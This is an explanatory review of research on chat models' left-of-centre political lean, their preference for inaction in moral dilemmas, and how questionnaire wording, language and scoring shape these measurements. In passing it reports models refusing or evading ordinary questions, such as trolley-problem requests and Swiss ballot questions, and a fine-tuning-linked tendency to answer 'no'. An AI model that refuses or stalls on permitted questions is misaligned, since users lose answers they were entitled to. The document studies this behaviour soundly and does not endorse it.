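# Progressive Political Lean and Preference for Inaction in Chat Models

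## The two findings and how they could conflict

Chat models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are language models that developers have trained to answer users in conversation. People consult them about politics and about right and wrong, and researchers have begun giving them the kinds of questions that pollsters and psychologists give to people. Studies have repeatedly found that chat models usually land left of centre on political questionnaires and often favour doing nothing in moral dilemmas. ("Lean", "favour" and "prefer" are shorthand in this literature for patterns in a model's answers.) These findings come from largely separate lines of research. They could conflict when a user asks whether a law, a custom or a social norm should change, because many left-wing positions call for change, while doing nothing usually leaves the law as it is.

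The political result comes mostly from questionnaires whose answers researchers can classify in advance as left-wing or right-wing. One common kind, the voting advice questionnaire, matches a person's answers to policy questions with those of parties or candidates. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the one that German voters consult before elections and found that popular models' answers aligned with those of left-leaning parties. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reviews the wider literature and describes the same result across dozens of models and in a range of countries, though its own experiment with real Swiss ballot proposals complicates that result.

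The other result comes from moral psychology. A dilemma sets out a hard choice, such as whether to permit an assisted suicide or to report wrongdoing at work, and asks what someone should do. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave such dilemmas to chat models and to people, and the models endorsed inaction more often than the people did. There are exceptions. In the trolley problem, where pulling a lever diverts a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several, OpenAI's o1-mini nearly always advised pulling the lever, according to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*

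### How a chat model is made

Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first train a base model to predict text, using an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and training adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually follows. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions occur in its training text.

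Fine-tuning turns the base model into a chat model. Developers train it on example answers, people rate the answers it produces, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Raters judge one reply at a time, so they cannot see when the model would have recommended the opposite outcome under a different wording. Maximilian Maier, one of the three researchers behind the dilemma study, told the news site PsyPost that he considers people's ratings of answers insufficient for detecting such biases (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*).

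Both tendencies seem to come partly from this second stage. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, measured a stronger left lean in fine-tuned models than in base models, and Cheung and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about inaction.

### Four separate tendencies

Left lean concerns the content of a policy. A model leans left if it agrees with left-wing or socially liberal positions more often than with right-wing or conservative ones. Faulborn and colleagues add a condition from political science, that an ideology has to be coherent. They therefore also give the models a politically reversed version of each statement, and a model that agrees with both versions does not count as leaning either way. To score a model, they subtract its share of disagreements from its share of agreements, which gives L for the left-wing statements and R for the right-wing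 ones. The lean is (R − L) / 2, which runs from −1 for a model that always takes the left-wing side to +1 for one that always takes the right-wing side. A model that agreed with every statement, or rejected every statement, would have a lean of 0 because L and R would be equal.

A preference for inaction concerns what the person deciding does, and defining it requires a default, which is what will happen if that person does nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a driver who has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road. In one version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely waits for the driver's word, and the driver must decide whether to have the friend do so. In the other, the friend is about to kill it anyway, and the driver must decide whether to stop the friend. Both versions have the same possible outcomes, but the default is continued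 suffering in the first and a quick death in the second. Two such versions of one dilemma are called paired frames.

Someone who thinks the deer should die answers yes to the first question and no to the second, and someone who thinks it should live gives the opposite answers. A model that answers no both times has favoured inaction twice and so has picked opposite fates for the same deer. Researchers count this pattern as a preference for inaction, or omission bias, and it implies no view about the deer. A single "no" cannot reveal the bias, because it could reflect either a settled view of the outcome or a reluctance to step in. Psychologists also use the term for a pattern of blame, and *CogBias* (2026) defines it as judging harm from an omission less severely than equal harm from an act. Paired questions record choices, so they do not measure blame directly.

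Change aversion is usually called status quo bias, which *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) describes as favouring current conditions over change whether or not that is rational. One of the founding experiments, by Samuelson and Zeckhauser, found it among 486 students who faced decisions about budgets, investments and jobs. Applied to laws and norms, it means favouring the rule in force because it is in force, whichever political direction the proposed change takes. Someone who opposes a reform because switching would cost too much, or because the old rule has worked well, is arguing on the merits. Someone who is averse to change would keep X where X is the law and Y where Y is the law, even if the circumstances were otherwise alike.

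Most laws stay in force until somebody repeals them, so doing nothing usually keeps the law in place. But when a law expires by itself, doing nothing changes the rules. Suppose a cap on rents lapses at the end of the year unless parliament renews it. Someone who prefers inaction would let the cap lapse, while someone averse to change would renew it. *CogBias* notes that Ritov and Baron separated the two biases in experiments with people in 1992.

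A "no" bias is a tendency to answer "no" regardless of what "no" stands for in the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example. You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? Answering "no" to both is incoherent, since the first answer keeps you on the call and the second takes you off it. A preference for inaction would produce "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying, so this pair of questions distinguishes the two tendencies. The deer questions cannot do that, because "no" means inaction in both.

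The "no" bias may not be general. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found it in English questions about legal texts, where most of the models shifted towards "no" whether they were asked "do you agree" or "do you disagree". German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, splits the bias into preferences for the word itself, for an option's place on the page, and for accepting or rejecting the proposal. The mix varied by model, and several of the newest models leaned towards acceptance.

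### The voting age in two countries

Suppose two invented countries differ only in their voting age, which is 18 in country A and 16 in country B. Here, 16 counts as the progressive position. Each country could keep its rule or adopt the other's, which gives four questions. Each tendency alone predicts a set of answers.

| Question | Left lean | Change aversion | "No" bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should A lower its voting age to 16? | Yes | No | No |
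| Should B raise its voting age to 18? | No | No | No |
| Should A keep its voting age of 18? | No | Yes | No |
| Should B keep its voting age of 16? | Yes | Yes | No |

A left-leaning model picks 16 in both countries, while a change-averse model picks 18 in A and 16 in B. A model biased toward "no" picks neither, since it rejects both the change and the existing rule in each country.

The table has no column for a preference for inaction because its prediction depends on what happens if parliament does nothing. As long as each voting age stays in force until parliament acts, the prediction is the same as for change aversion. If A's law were about to lapse and the voting age would then drop to 16 automatically, a model that prefers inaction would let it drop, while a change-averse model would have parliament renew the limit of 18.

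Left lean and change aversion lead to different answers only when the existing rule is conservative and the proposed change is progressive, as in country A. When the rule is already progressive, as in country B, a left-leaning model and a change-averse model would both answer in favor of keeping it, so no number of questions about such rules would distinguish them. A question about abolishing an established minimum wage has this weakness. The Swiss questionnaire that Barmettler used includes a more informative item, on introducing a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

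A single answer reveals little even then. A "no" to lowering the voting age in A fits both change aversion and a "no" bias, and a "no" to raising it in B fits every column of the table. The four answers together do better. Let p₁ to p₄ be the shares of "yes" answers that a model gives to the four questions over many repetitions, in the order of the table. Then:

- left lean = (p₁ − p₂ − p₃ + p₄) / 2
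- change aversion = (p₃ + p₄ − p₁ − p₂) / 2
- "no" bias = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 2

Each score runs from −1 to 1, and a model that shows one tendency perfectly scores 1 on it and 0 on the other two. Suppose a model says yes 40 per cent of the time to the first question, never to the second, 40 per cent of the time to the third and 80 per cent of the time to the fourth. It scores 0.4 on left lean, 0.4 on change aversion and 0.2 on "no" bias. In country A, left lean and change aversion cancel out, and the model looks close to undecided. In country B they reinforce each other, and it looks firmly in favour of a voting age of 16. Someone who asked only about country A might conclude that the model had no lean on the voting age.

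The arithmetic assumes that the tendencies add up, which is probably too simple. In Huang's experiments, wording had the largest effect on dilemmas where a model was close to a tie, and no effect where the model's judgement was firm. A "no" bias could therefore flip a model's answers on a political issue where it is close to a tie, but have no effect on one where it leans strongly.

In one dilemma from the inaction research, models had to decide whether to legalise a controversial practice with benefits for public health. By Dolan's account, they tended to recommend keeping the law as it was. If legalisation counts as the progressive option, this is the same situation as in country A. Keeping the law meant doing nothing, and in a question of the form "should this be legal?" it would also have meant answering "no". The recommendation alone therefore cannot show whether it came from a preference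 for inaction or a tendency to answer "no". At most it suggests that any left lean on that issue was too weak to prevail.

### Declining to take a side

A model may also decline to give any of the answers in the table. This is different from a preference for inaction, where the model recommends that the person in the story hold back. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* separates two forms of declining, evasive remarks about the complexity of ethics and flat refusals to help. Across 1,000 requests about the trolley problem, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave evasive answers 26.1 per cent of the time and refused 1.7 per cent of the time. The smaller o1-mini almost never did either on that problem, but it refused a third of the requests about a variant in which stopping the tram means pushing a man to his death. Refusals can also depend on context. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all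 of Barmettler's ballot questions in their shortest German form and far fewer when the full official booklet came with them.

Researchers handle these non-answers differently, which affects the scores. Faulborn and colleagues include neutral answers in the total, so frequent neutral answers pull a model's measured lean towards zero. Lee and colleagues calculate their rates only from pairs with two readable answers, which excludes refusals. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* followed up replies like "as an AI, I have no moral preferences" with a second prompt that told the model to choose. The resulting answer shows which option the model picks under pressure, which may differ from what an ordinary user would have read.

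Models can also take a side without being explicitly asked for their opinion. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models as writing assistants on issues that mostly lack a social consensus, using prompts that did not ask for any particular stance. Every model wrote from a consistent position on at least 70 per cent of the issues.

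## Whether left-wing views and resistance to change go together in people

Psychologists disagree about how closely right-wing views and resistance to change go together in people. The word "conservative" suggests a link because people use it for both, but philosophers have separated the two meanings. If people with left-wing views reliably welcomed change, a chat model that takes left-wing positions but prefers to leave things as they are would be an odd mixture.

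### Doctrine and disposition

In *On Being Conservative* (1991), the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott treats conservatism as a disposition to enjoy what is at hand instead of wishing for something else, and not as a doctrine about matters such as property, taxation or religion. *Michael Oakeshott on being a conservative* quotes a passage in which he says that people with this disposition enjoy the present because it is familiar. They need not think the present arrangement ancient, or better than every alternative. In another passage, in *Oakeshott on Being a Conservative*, he says the disposition is weak where the present offers little to enjoy, and strongest where people have much to enjoy and could easily lose it.

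Someone like this could have almost any political views. A person who has relied on a public health service all their life may resist every plan to reform it, and in many countries that service was a left-wing achievement.

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, defended a version of the disposition from the left. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. People may value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for how much value it has. They may also value it because of its special relation to them. A town could keep its old library on either ground, even if a new one would be better. The bias is not absolute, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes in its review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains the essay. It also covers only things that have value, so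 it gives no reason to keep a law merely because it exists. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, on the blog Crooked Timber, Harry (2007) described Cohen as a Marxist who endorsed conservatism and remained a socialist.

In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) replies to Cohen with a simpler reason for keeping things. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, even those of fairly neutral value, and breaking an attachment hurts. On this account, a custom can deserve some protection without being especially good, but only while people are attached to it.

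### Resistance to change and acceptance of inequality

Left-wing views and a liking for the familiar are therefore compatible, but the combination could still be rare. Jost, Glaser and colleagues (2003), in *Political conservatism as motivated social cognition*, give a reason to expect it to be rare. They hold that political conservatism has two core components, resistance to change and the justification of inequality, and that people adopt it partly to manage uncertainty and threat. Change brings uncertainty, so people who find uncertainty hard to bear have a motive to oppose change.

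Jost and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, with 88 samples from 12 countries and 22,818 cases. They report correlations between psychological traits and political conservatism, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. The correlation is .50 for anxiety about death, .34 for dogmatism and intolerance of ambiguity, .26 for the need for order and structure, and −.32 for openness to experience. These correlations allow for many exceptions. If need for order and conservatism both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .26 implies that about 42 per cent of the more left-wing half of a population has an above-average need for order. For death anxiety, the figure would be a third. The traits are also only supposed causes of resistance to change, not measures of how people respond to a proposed reform.

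Greenberg and Jonas, in *Psychological Motives and Political Orientation* (2003), dispute the claim that resistance to change is part of the core of conservatism. They point out that Ronald Reagan ran for president on a platform of change and that American conservatives continually demand lower taxes and less regulation. Jost and colleagues had argued that right-wing radicals appeal to an idealised past. Greenberg and Jonas reply that all political movements borrow from the past, and that the market reforms in former Soviet countries had no such past to restore because they followed communism. They add that the governments of the Soviet Union, China and Cuba resisted change for decades. The inequality component seems to them better supported, although they note that communist states had their own hierarchies of privilege in housing and health care.

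The examples of governments are limited evidence, because any government has an interest in preserving its own power. Greenberg and Jonas cite more useful survey evidence from Russia. Researchers there measured authoritarianism, which combines submission to established authorities, hostility that those authorities appear to approve of, and adherence to convention. In 1989, 1991 and 1993, Russians who scored higher were more favourable to communism and more opposed to capitalism, whereas high scorers in Western samples tend to hold right-wing views. A plausible explanation is that people attached to the established order defend whichever one they live under, and nearly all the samples in the meta-analysis came from countries without a far-left government. Greenberg and Jonas accept that the traits account for a small part of the variation in conservatism in those countries.

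The pattern depends on the issue. In their review, Malka and Soto (2015) found that people with strong needs for security and certainty consistently hold more traditional views on cultural questions. On economic questions, politicians and activists with these needs lean right, but the evidence for ordinary citizens is less consistent, perhaps because they can find security in a welfare state as well as in old customs.

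In four studies in Germany, Proch, Elad-Strenger and Kessler (*Liberalism and Conservatism, for a Change!*, 2019) compared how liberals and conservatives felt about change across a range of social and political issues. ("Liberal" here has its American meaning, left of centre.) They found no evidence that either side was generally more inclined to accept or resist change. They also question the usual defence of the view that conservatives resist change more than liberals. According to Heterodox Academy, that defence is to classify right-wing change as reactionary and therefore different from progressive change.

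The German result is compatible with a weak link between conservatism and a need for order, since the two lines of research measure different things. But it is a reason to ask which changes people resist, rather than whether they resist change in general. A list of mostly left-wing reforms will make conservatives look averse to change, and a list of proposed cuts to public services would do the same to the left.

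### Inaction and ideology in moral dilemmas

A preference for inaction needs separate evidence, and the ordinary trolley problem cannot provide it. Pulling the lever saves more lives but breaks a norm against killing, and it is the only action available. A person who does not pull it may be respecting the norm or may just prefer not to act.

Psychologists built the CNI model to separate these explanations by measuring sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and general preference for inaction. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) illustrates it with four versions of a story about a hospital director whose student volunteer has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, the only drug that stops the virus from spreading would kill the student, who has an immune deficiency, so a norm against killing forbids the director from giving it to her. In the other two, the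 student will die of the virus unless she goes home for treatment, but taking her out of quarantine might spread it. Here a norm of care requires the director to act. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and the elderly in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other, which determines whether acting does more good than harm.

The model treats each answer as the outcome of up to three steps. The person goes by the consequences with probability C. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability N. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. G is the probability of reaching the last step and acting, (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

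| Proposed action | Virus | Norm | More good than harm? | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | Deadly | Forbids it | Yes | C + G |
| Give the drug | Cramps | Forbids it | No | G |
| Send her home | Cramps | Requires it | Yes | C + (1 − C)N + G |
| Send her home | Deadly | Requires it | No | (1 − C)N + G |

Suppose people choose to act 46.8, 16.8, 74.8 and 44.8 per cent of the time, in the order of the table. Under either norm, they act 30 points more often when acting does more good than harm, so C is 0.3. They act 28 points more often when the norm requires action than when it forbids it. This difference equals (1 − C)N, so N is 0.4. G is 0.168, so I is 0.6, a mild preference for inaction, since 0.5 is neutral. Real answers don't fit the equations this exactly, so researchers use the values of C, N and I that fit best.

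Earlier trolley studies had found liberals more willing than conservatives to sacrifice one person to save several. One possible explanation was that conservatives dislike interfering with the current state of affairs. *Political Ideology and Moral Dilemma Judgments* (Luke and Gawronski, 2021) tested this explanation using the CNI model in two US studies and one UK study, with 996 participants in total. Conservatives were less sensitive than liberals to overall consequences, but the difference was small, with correlations of .12 to .13. Ideology had no significant association with sensitivity to norms or with preference for inaction.

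The missing association between inaction and ideology should be treated with some caution because the I score is noisy. When American online workers answered the dilemmas twice, a month apart, their C scores correlated at .81 and their N scores at .84, but their I scores at only .41. This noise shrinks any correlation with ideology. With a reliability of .41, a true correlation of .30 would appear as about .19, and a true correlation of .12 as about .08. Studies with a few hundred people each would probably detect .19 but could easily miss .08. *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, a response to Gawronski's group, also questions whether the design is much use for measuring general biases towards action or inaction. Luke and Gawronski's studies therefore count against a strong link between inaction and ideology, but not against a weak one.

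Circumstances seem to affect how strongly people prefer inaction. Gawronski, Ng and Dale, in *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, describe two studies in which people who had to do another mental task at the same time preferred inaction more, but their sensitivity to consequences and norms did not change. They suggest that people hold back when they feel unable to make a well-informed decision, because harm through inaction seems less serious to them. Acute stress had a similar effect on Chinese students.

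On this evidence, left-wing people are about as likely as right-wing people to prefer inaction. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested favoured inaction, and nothing in the human data suggests that a left lean should keep a chat model from doing so.

### Telling bias from justified caution

People favour existing arrangements, sometimes strongly. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep what they had, and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3 per cent kept theirs and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one. The comparison follows the same logic as the one between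 the two countries with different voting ages. The results do not by themselves prove that customers made an error, since households may have adapted to the service they had.

Bostrom and Ord use the term status quo bias only for irrational preferences for the status quo, and they propose a reversal test to detect them. If a person thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too, they need to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias. A quantity that could take many values has only a few where every small change would make things worse, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

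Bostrom and Ord illustrate the test with a safe method of raising human intelligence. Most people who object to it would also object to lowering intelligence, so they need to explain why the current level is best. Similarly, someone who opposes changing the voting age from 18 to either 16 or 20 has to say what is special about 18. They may have a good answer, for instance that people take on other adult responsibilities at that age. Unlike the four questions about countries A and B, the test needs only one country, but it shows where people need to give reasons and doesn't produce a score. It also works only for quantities that can move both ways, and many disputed norms, such as whether to permit assisted suicide, are closer to yes-or-no questions.

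An existing rule can be worth keeping even if it is not the best one. Bostrom and Ord observe that few people doubt the metric system is superior, yet the cost of switching might still outweigh the benefit for the United States. They add that people easily exaggerate such costs, and that the costs arise once while the benefits of a better arrangement continue.

To take these difficulties into account, they propose a double reversal test. Imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and that a permanent treatment would exactly offset the damage. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison disappears, and intelligence will rise above its original level unless somebody intervenes. If nobody would want to poison the water again to prevent the rise, there is a strong case that the treatment would have been good even without the poison,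 because it would have led to the same higher intelligence and the same difficulties in adjusting to it.

A minimum wage allows a similar experiment. In it, inflation erodes the wage's real value, parliament raises the wage to compensate, and prices later fall back, leaving the real wage higher than at the start. A person who opposed any real increase at the outset, but would now leave the wage alone, may have been attached to the old figure. They may also think that cutting people's pay causes trouble that a lower wage from the beginning would not have caused. The test is less decisive than the poison story because undoing the rise causes problems of its own.

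Uncertainty is another reason for caution, but how much caution it justifies is disputed. Bostrom and Ord argue that it favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains, and that unexpected results can be good as well as bad. An essay for Liberty Fund (2020) argues that if we are bad at predicting the effects of a large change, we should presume that it will turn out about as well as large changes do on average. In a society that is doing better than most, this creates a strong presumption against the change. The same argument favours reform in a society that is poorer, less healthy and less happy than average, so it cannot justify a preference for the existing rule everywhere.

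A norm may also serve a function that nobody has identified. When shops close on Sundays, for example, most people get the same day off, a benefit that a critic who looks only at lost trade would miss. Bostrom and Ord discuss a similar argument in biology, that evolution has already tuned our traits. They accept it for the ratio of heart size to body size but not for intelligence, partly because conditions have changed since our ancestors' time and partly because evolution selects for reproduction, not well-being. Both doubts also apply to norms, since a custom may have outlived the conditions that made it useful or survived because it suited powerful people. The possibility of a hidden function is a reason to find out what happened where people gave up the norm, and it matters less once we have that evidence.

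## What political questionnaires and open political questions show

Knowing that a person holds left-wing views is little help in predicting whether they will resist a particular change. Even calling a chat model "left-wing" requires care, because most of the evidence comes from questionnaires meant for people, and a model's score depends on how researchers ask the questions and count the answers.

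### From a statement to a score

A researcher gives the model a statement and a list of permitted answers, usually with an instruction to pick one. A program converts the answers into numbers and adds them up. Many studies use the Political Compass, a popular online test with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, both running from −10 to +10.

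The test's owners do not publish their scoring rules, so researchers reconstruct them or decide which side each statement favours. Faulborn and colleagues coded the statements themselves. They also criticise the test because some statements are loaded and others, such as one about astrology, are unrelated to politics, so they added questions from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades.

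One of the survey's statements is that the government should take more responsibility for making sure everyone is provided for, and agreeing with it counts as left-wing on the economic axis. Faulborn and colleagues gave the models each statement in its original form, a rewording and a political reversal. They combined each version with ten different openings and asked each combination three times, which makes 90 answers per statement. If a model's 60 answers to the original and the rewording include 42 that agree, 6 that disagree and 12 that are neutral, L is (42 − 6) / 60, or 0.6. The reversal is that people should take more responsibility for themselves, and the model's 30 answers to it might include 12 that agree, 12 that disagree and 6 that are neutral. If the reversal counts as right-wing, R is (12 − 12) / 30, or 0, and the model's lean on this item is (0 − 0.6) / 2, or −0.3.

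Without the neutral answers, L would be 36 / 48, or 0.75, and the lean would be −0.375. *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) uses a version of the same formula but allows models only to agree or disagree, so its scores will tend to be further from zero, even for a model with the same pattern of opinions.

The choice of statements also affects how a model scores. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, agreed with both the survey statement about government responsibility and a Political Compass statement that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support. Both statements concern public assistance, and many people would agree with both, but agreeing with the first counts as left-wing and agreeing with the second counts as right-wing.

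Voting advice questionnaires avoid some of this coding because researchers can compare a model's answers directly with those of the parties. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, did this with 239 statements from seven European countries. Left-wing and centrist parties agreed with more of the statements than right-wing parties, so a model that agreed with everything would have looked left-wing. The researchers therefore examined agreements and disagreements separately. The models they tested still matched left-wing parties best, even on the statements the models rejected, where a habit of saying no would have made them look right-wing.

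### Where the models land

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys and found that fine-tuned models were further left than base models. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and found 23 of them left of centre.

The lean was not always large. Faulborn and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4 and found none that was clearly right-wing, but GPT-4 was close to the centre. Even the models furthest left reached only the middle of the left-libertarian quarter of the chart.

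Newer models have scored well to the left on the Political Compass. Löhr and colleagues tested eight, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-R1. On axes running from −1 to +1, all were economically left-wing (−0.57 to −0.92) and socially libertarian (−0.25 to −0.81). The models were not allowed to give neutral answers, which may partly explain these scores. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three questionnaires to 26 models ten times each, and report that 96.3 per cent of the models were in the left-libertarian quadrant. Those models were available in late 2025.

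"Libertarian" may be a misleading name for what the social axis measures in chat models. Sakhawat and colleagues compared scores on this axis with two scales from another test, SapplyValues. Across models, the scores barely correlated with the scale for authority and liberty (.03) but correlated strongly with the scale for cultural progressivism (.72). A model that scores as libertarian may therefore give culturally progressive answers without showing particular distrust of state authority.

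The language of the question also affects the answers, as Exler and colleagues found with the German voting questionnaire. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass test to seven models in 14 languages, with 11 phrasings of the instruction in each language. English answers were among the furthest left, particularly in the larger models. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian answers often departed from this pattern. In Turkish, the smaller of two Aya Expanse models scored well inside the right-authoritarian quarter, and the larger one was nearer the centre.

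Löhr and colleagues also found large differences when they gave some models the test in another language. The table adds three of the largest shifts to the models' English scores. Negative numbers mean left-wing or libertarian.

| Model | Economic, English | Social, English | Other language | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.81 | −0.43 | French | −0.57 | −0.21 |
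| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | −0.70 | −0.25 | Czech | −0.35 | +0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.83 | −0.73 | Czech | −0.33 | −0.16 |

The economic lean shrinks but remains in all three cases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite crosses to the authoritarian side of the social axis. Meta's Llama models change much less. Some of these shifts could come from translation, since a statement may sound milder or harsher in Czech than in English. Either way, a model's English score poorly predicts the answers a Czech user would get.

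### Issues on which the lean weakens or reverses

A position on two axes is an average over many issues. To examine the issues separately, Ceron and colleagues sorted their statements into eight policy areas taken from Smartvote, the Swiss questionnaire that Barmettler also used. They kept only statements on which a model's answer stayed consistent across several tests, including rewording, negation and reordering the answer options. They then scored each area from −1 (consistent opposition to a policy direction) to +1 (consistent support).

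The medium-sized and large models supported a bigger welfare state, a liberal society and, to varying degrees, environmental protection. But they also gave moderate support to free-market policies and restraint in public spending, which are more typical of right-wing parties. They generally took no clear side on migration, one of the issues that most divides left and right. GPT-3.5 and the two larger Llama 2 models also favoured law and order, a category that covers discipline and public safety and is usually associated with the right. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the models have political biases but no consistent political worldview.

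All of these models are several generations old, and the Political Compass studies of newer models cannot confirm or refute the reversal on law and order because they report positions on broad axes. The finding also does not show what kind of law and order the models favoured. Support for existing criminal penalties and support for harsher ones would both count, but only the second would mean favouring a change.

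In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3-mini, on 24 topics. They asked each question in three wordings and took the majority answer. On 11 topics, all nine models gave the same answer, for example that women should have equal rights, that American foreign policy is imperialist and that promoting democracy is good foreign policy. Seven gave answers against a role for religion in organising social life and politics.

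Most of the 24 topics concern foreign policy or the conduct of particular countries and do not fit easily on a left-right scale. One of the few about a social norm asks whether children should have the right to make the main decisions about themselves. Seven models said no, and only Grok-3-mini and a small Llama 3 model said yes. If children's autonomy counts as the progressive position, most of these models took the conservative side, which is also closer to current practice. But their answers were not firm, since five of the nine gave the opposite answer to at least one of the three wordings.

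The researchers also supplied arguments, reversed the question and translated it. The models kept the same stance throughout in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and topic (55 per cent). Translation had the largest effect. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to favour the side whose language the researchers used. Only DeepSeek, the one model from a Chinese company, defended China's treatment of minorities.

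### When researchers change the question

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) made the best-known challenge to these scores in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They reviewed 12 earlier studies that used the Political Compass with language models and found that 10 had pressed the models to choose one of the four answers. When Röttger and colleagues offered the same four answers without insisting on a choice, all ten models they tested often failed to choose. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for 75.8 per cent of the statements.

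They then read 100 of the replies that did not fit the format. Of these, 95 per cent included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63 per cent included arguments for both sides, and 22 per cent included arguments for only one. A forced choice replaces such replies with a definite position, so it is hard to call the result the model's real view.

The exact wording of the prompt also affected the results. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one when the researchers asked how it "perceives" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when they told it to "state" its opinion. Across ten such phrasings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B on 14, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant every time.

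Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, likewise found that phrasing can significantly shift the scores, while ordinary text-generation settings hardly affect them. Models also have trouble with negation. Someone who agrees with a statement should normally disagree with its negation, and Ceron and colleagues measured this on a scale where values closer to −1 mean more consistent reversal. Six people averaged −0.69, and the best model scored −0.36.

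Sakhawat and colleagues offer a partial reply. They gave seven models ten phrasings based on those of Röttger and colleagues. The choice of model explained between 90 and 98 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the axis, and the phrasing explained less than 2 per cent. The models mostly kept the same order from one phrasing to another, which they would not have done if wording produced most of the differences between them.

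This is good evidence that models differ in their overall position, but weaker evidence of their position on any single issue. Each score adds up dozens of answers, so contradictions on individual statements can cancel out and leave the total nearly unchanged. Sakhawat and colleagues also changed only the text around the statements, because rewording the statements in a standard test would require new evidence that the test still measured the same thing. Someone who asks a model about one law relies on a single answer, and Röttger and colleagues found the most instability in individual answers.

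The percentages also depend on what researchers choose to vary. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) varied the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, and included politically extreme framings. The framing explained 88 per cent of the variation on the economic axis and 93 per cent on the social one, while differences between models explained less than 3 per cent. The two studies are compatible, because telling a model to adopt a political outlook can change its answers far more than rewording a question without changing its meaning. Sakhawat's figures are more relevant to someone who asks a model a plain question, and the system-prompt figures to a company that builds a product on a model.

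Differences between models also exceeded the variation in each model's repeated scores when the models judged particular actions. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked models to score 40 actions by presidents, twice a day for 30 days. Two same-day scores from one model differed on average by 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude models and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Scores from different models differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, while scores from two settings of the same Claude Opus model differed by 0.38.

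### Open answers and how users perceive them

People rarely ask a chat model to choose from four options, so several researchers have examined longer answers. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write texts, such as opinion pieces and blog posts, that took a clear stance on the Political Compass statements. For 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in its texts. Mistral 7B did the same for 23 statements. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement.

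About two thirds of the changes on economic statements were from left to right when the models wrote freely. The one-way change from agreement to disagreement suggests that this may reflect a general tendency to disagree in open texts, which Röttger and colleagues also mention, rather than more right-wing views. Such a tendency would shift the score even if the model's view of economics had not changed. It resembles the "no" bias, although in an essay the model rejects a proposition instead of answering "no".

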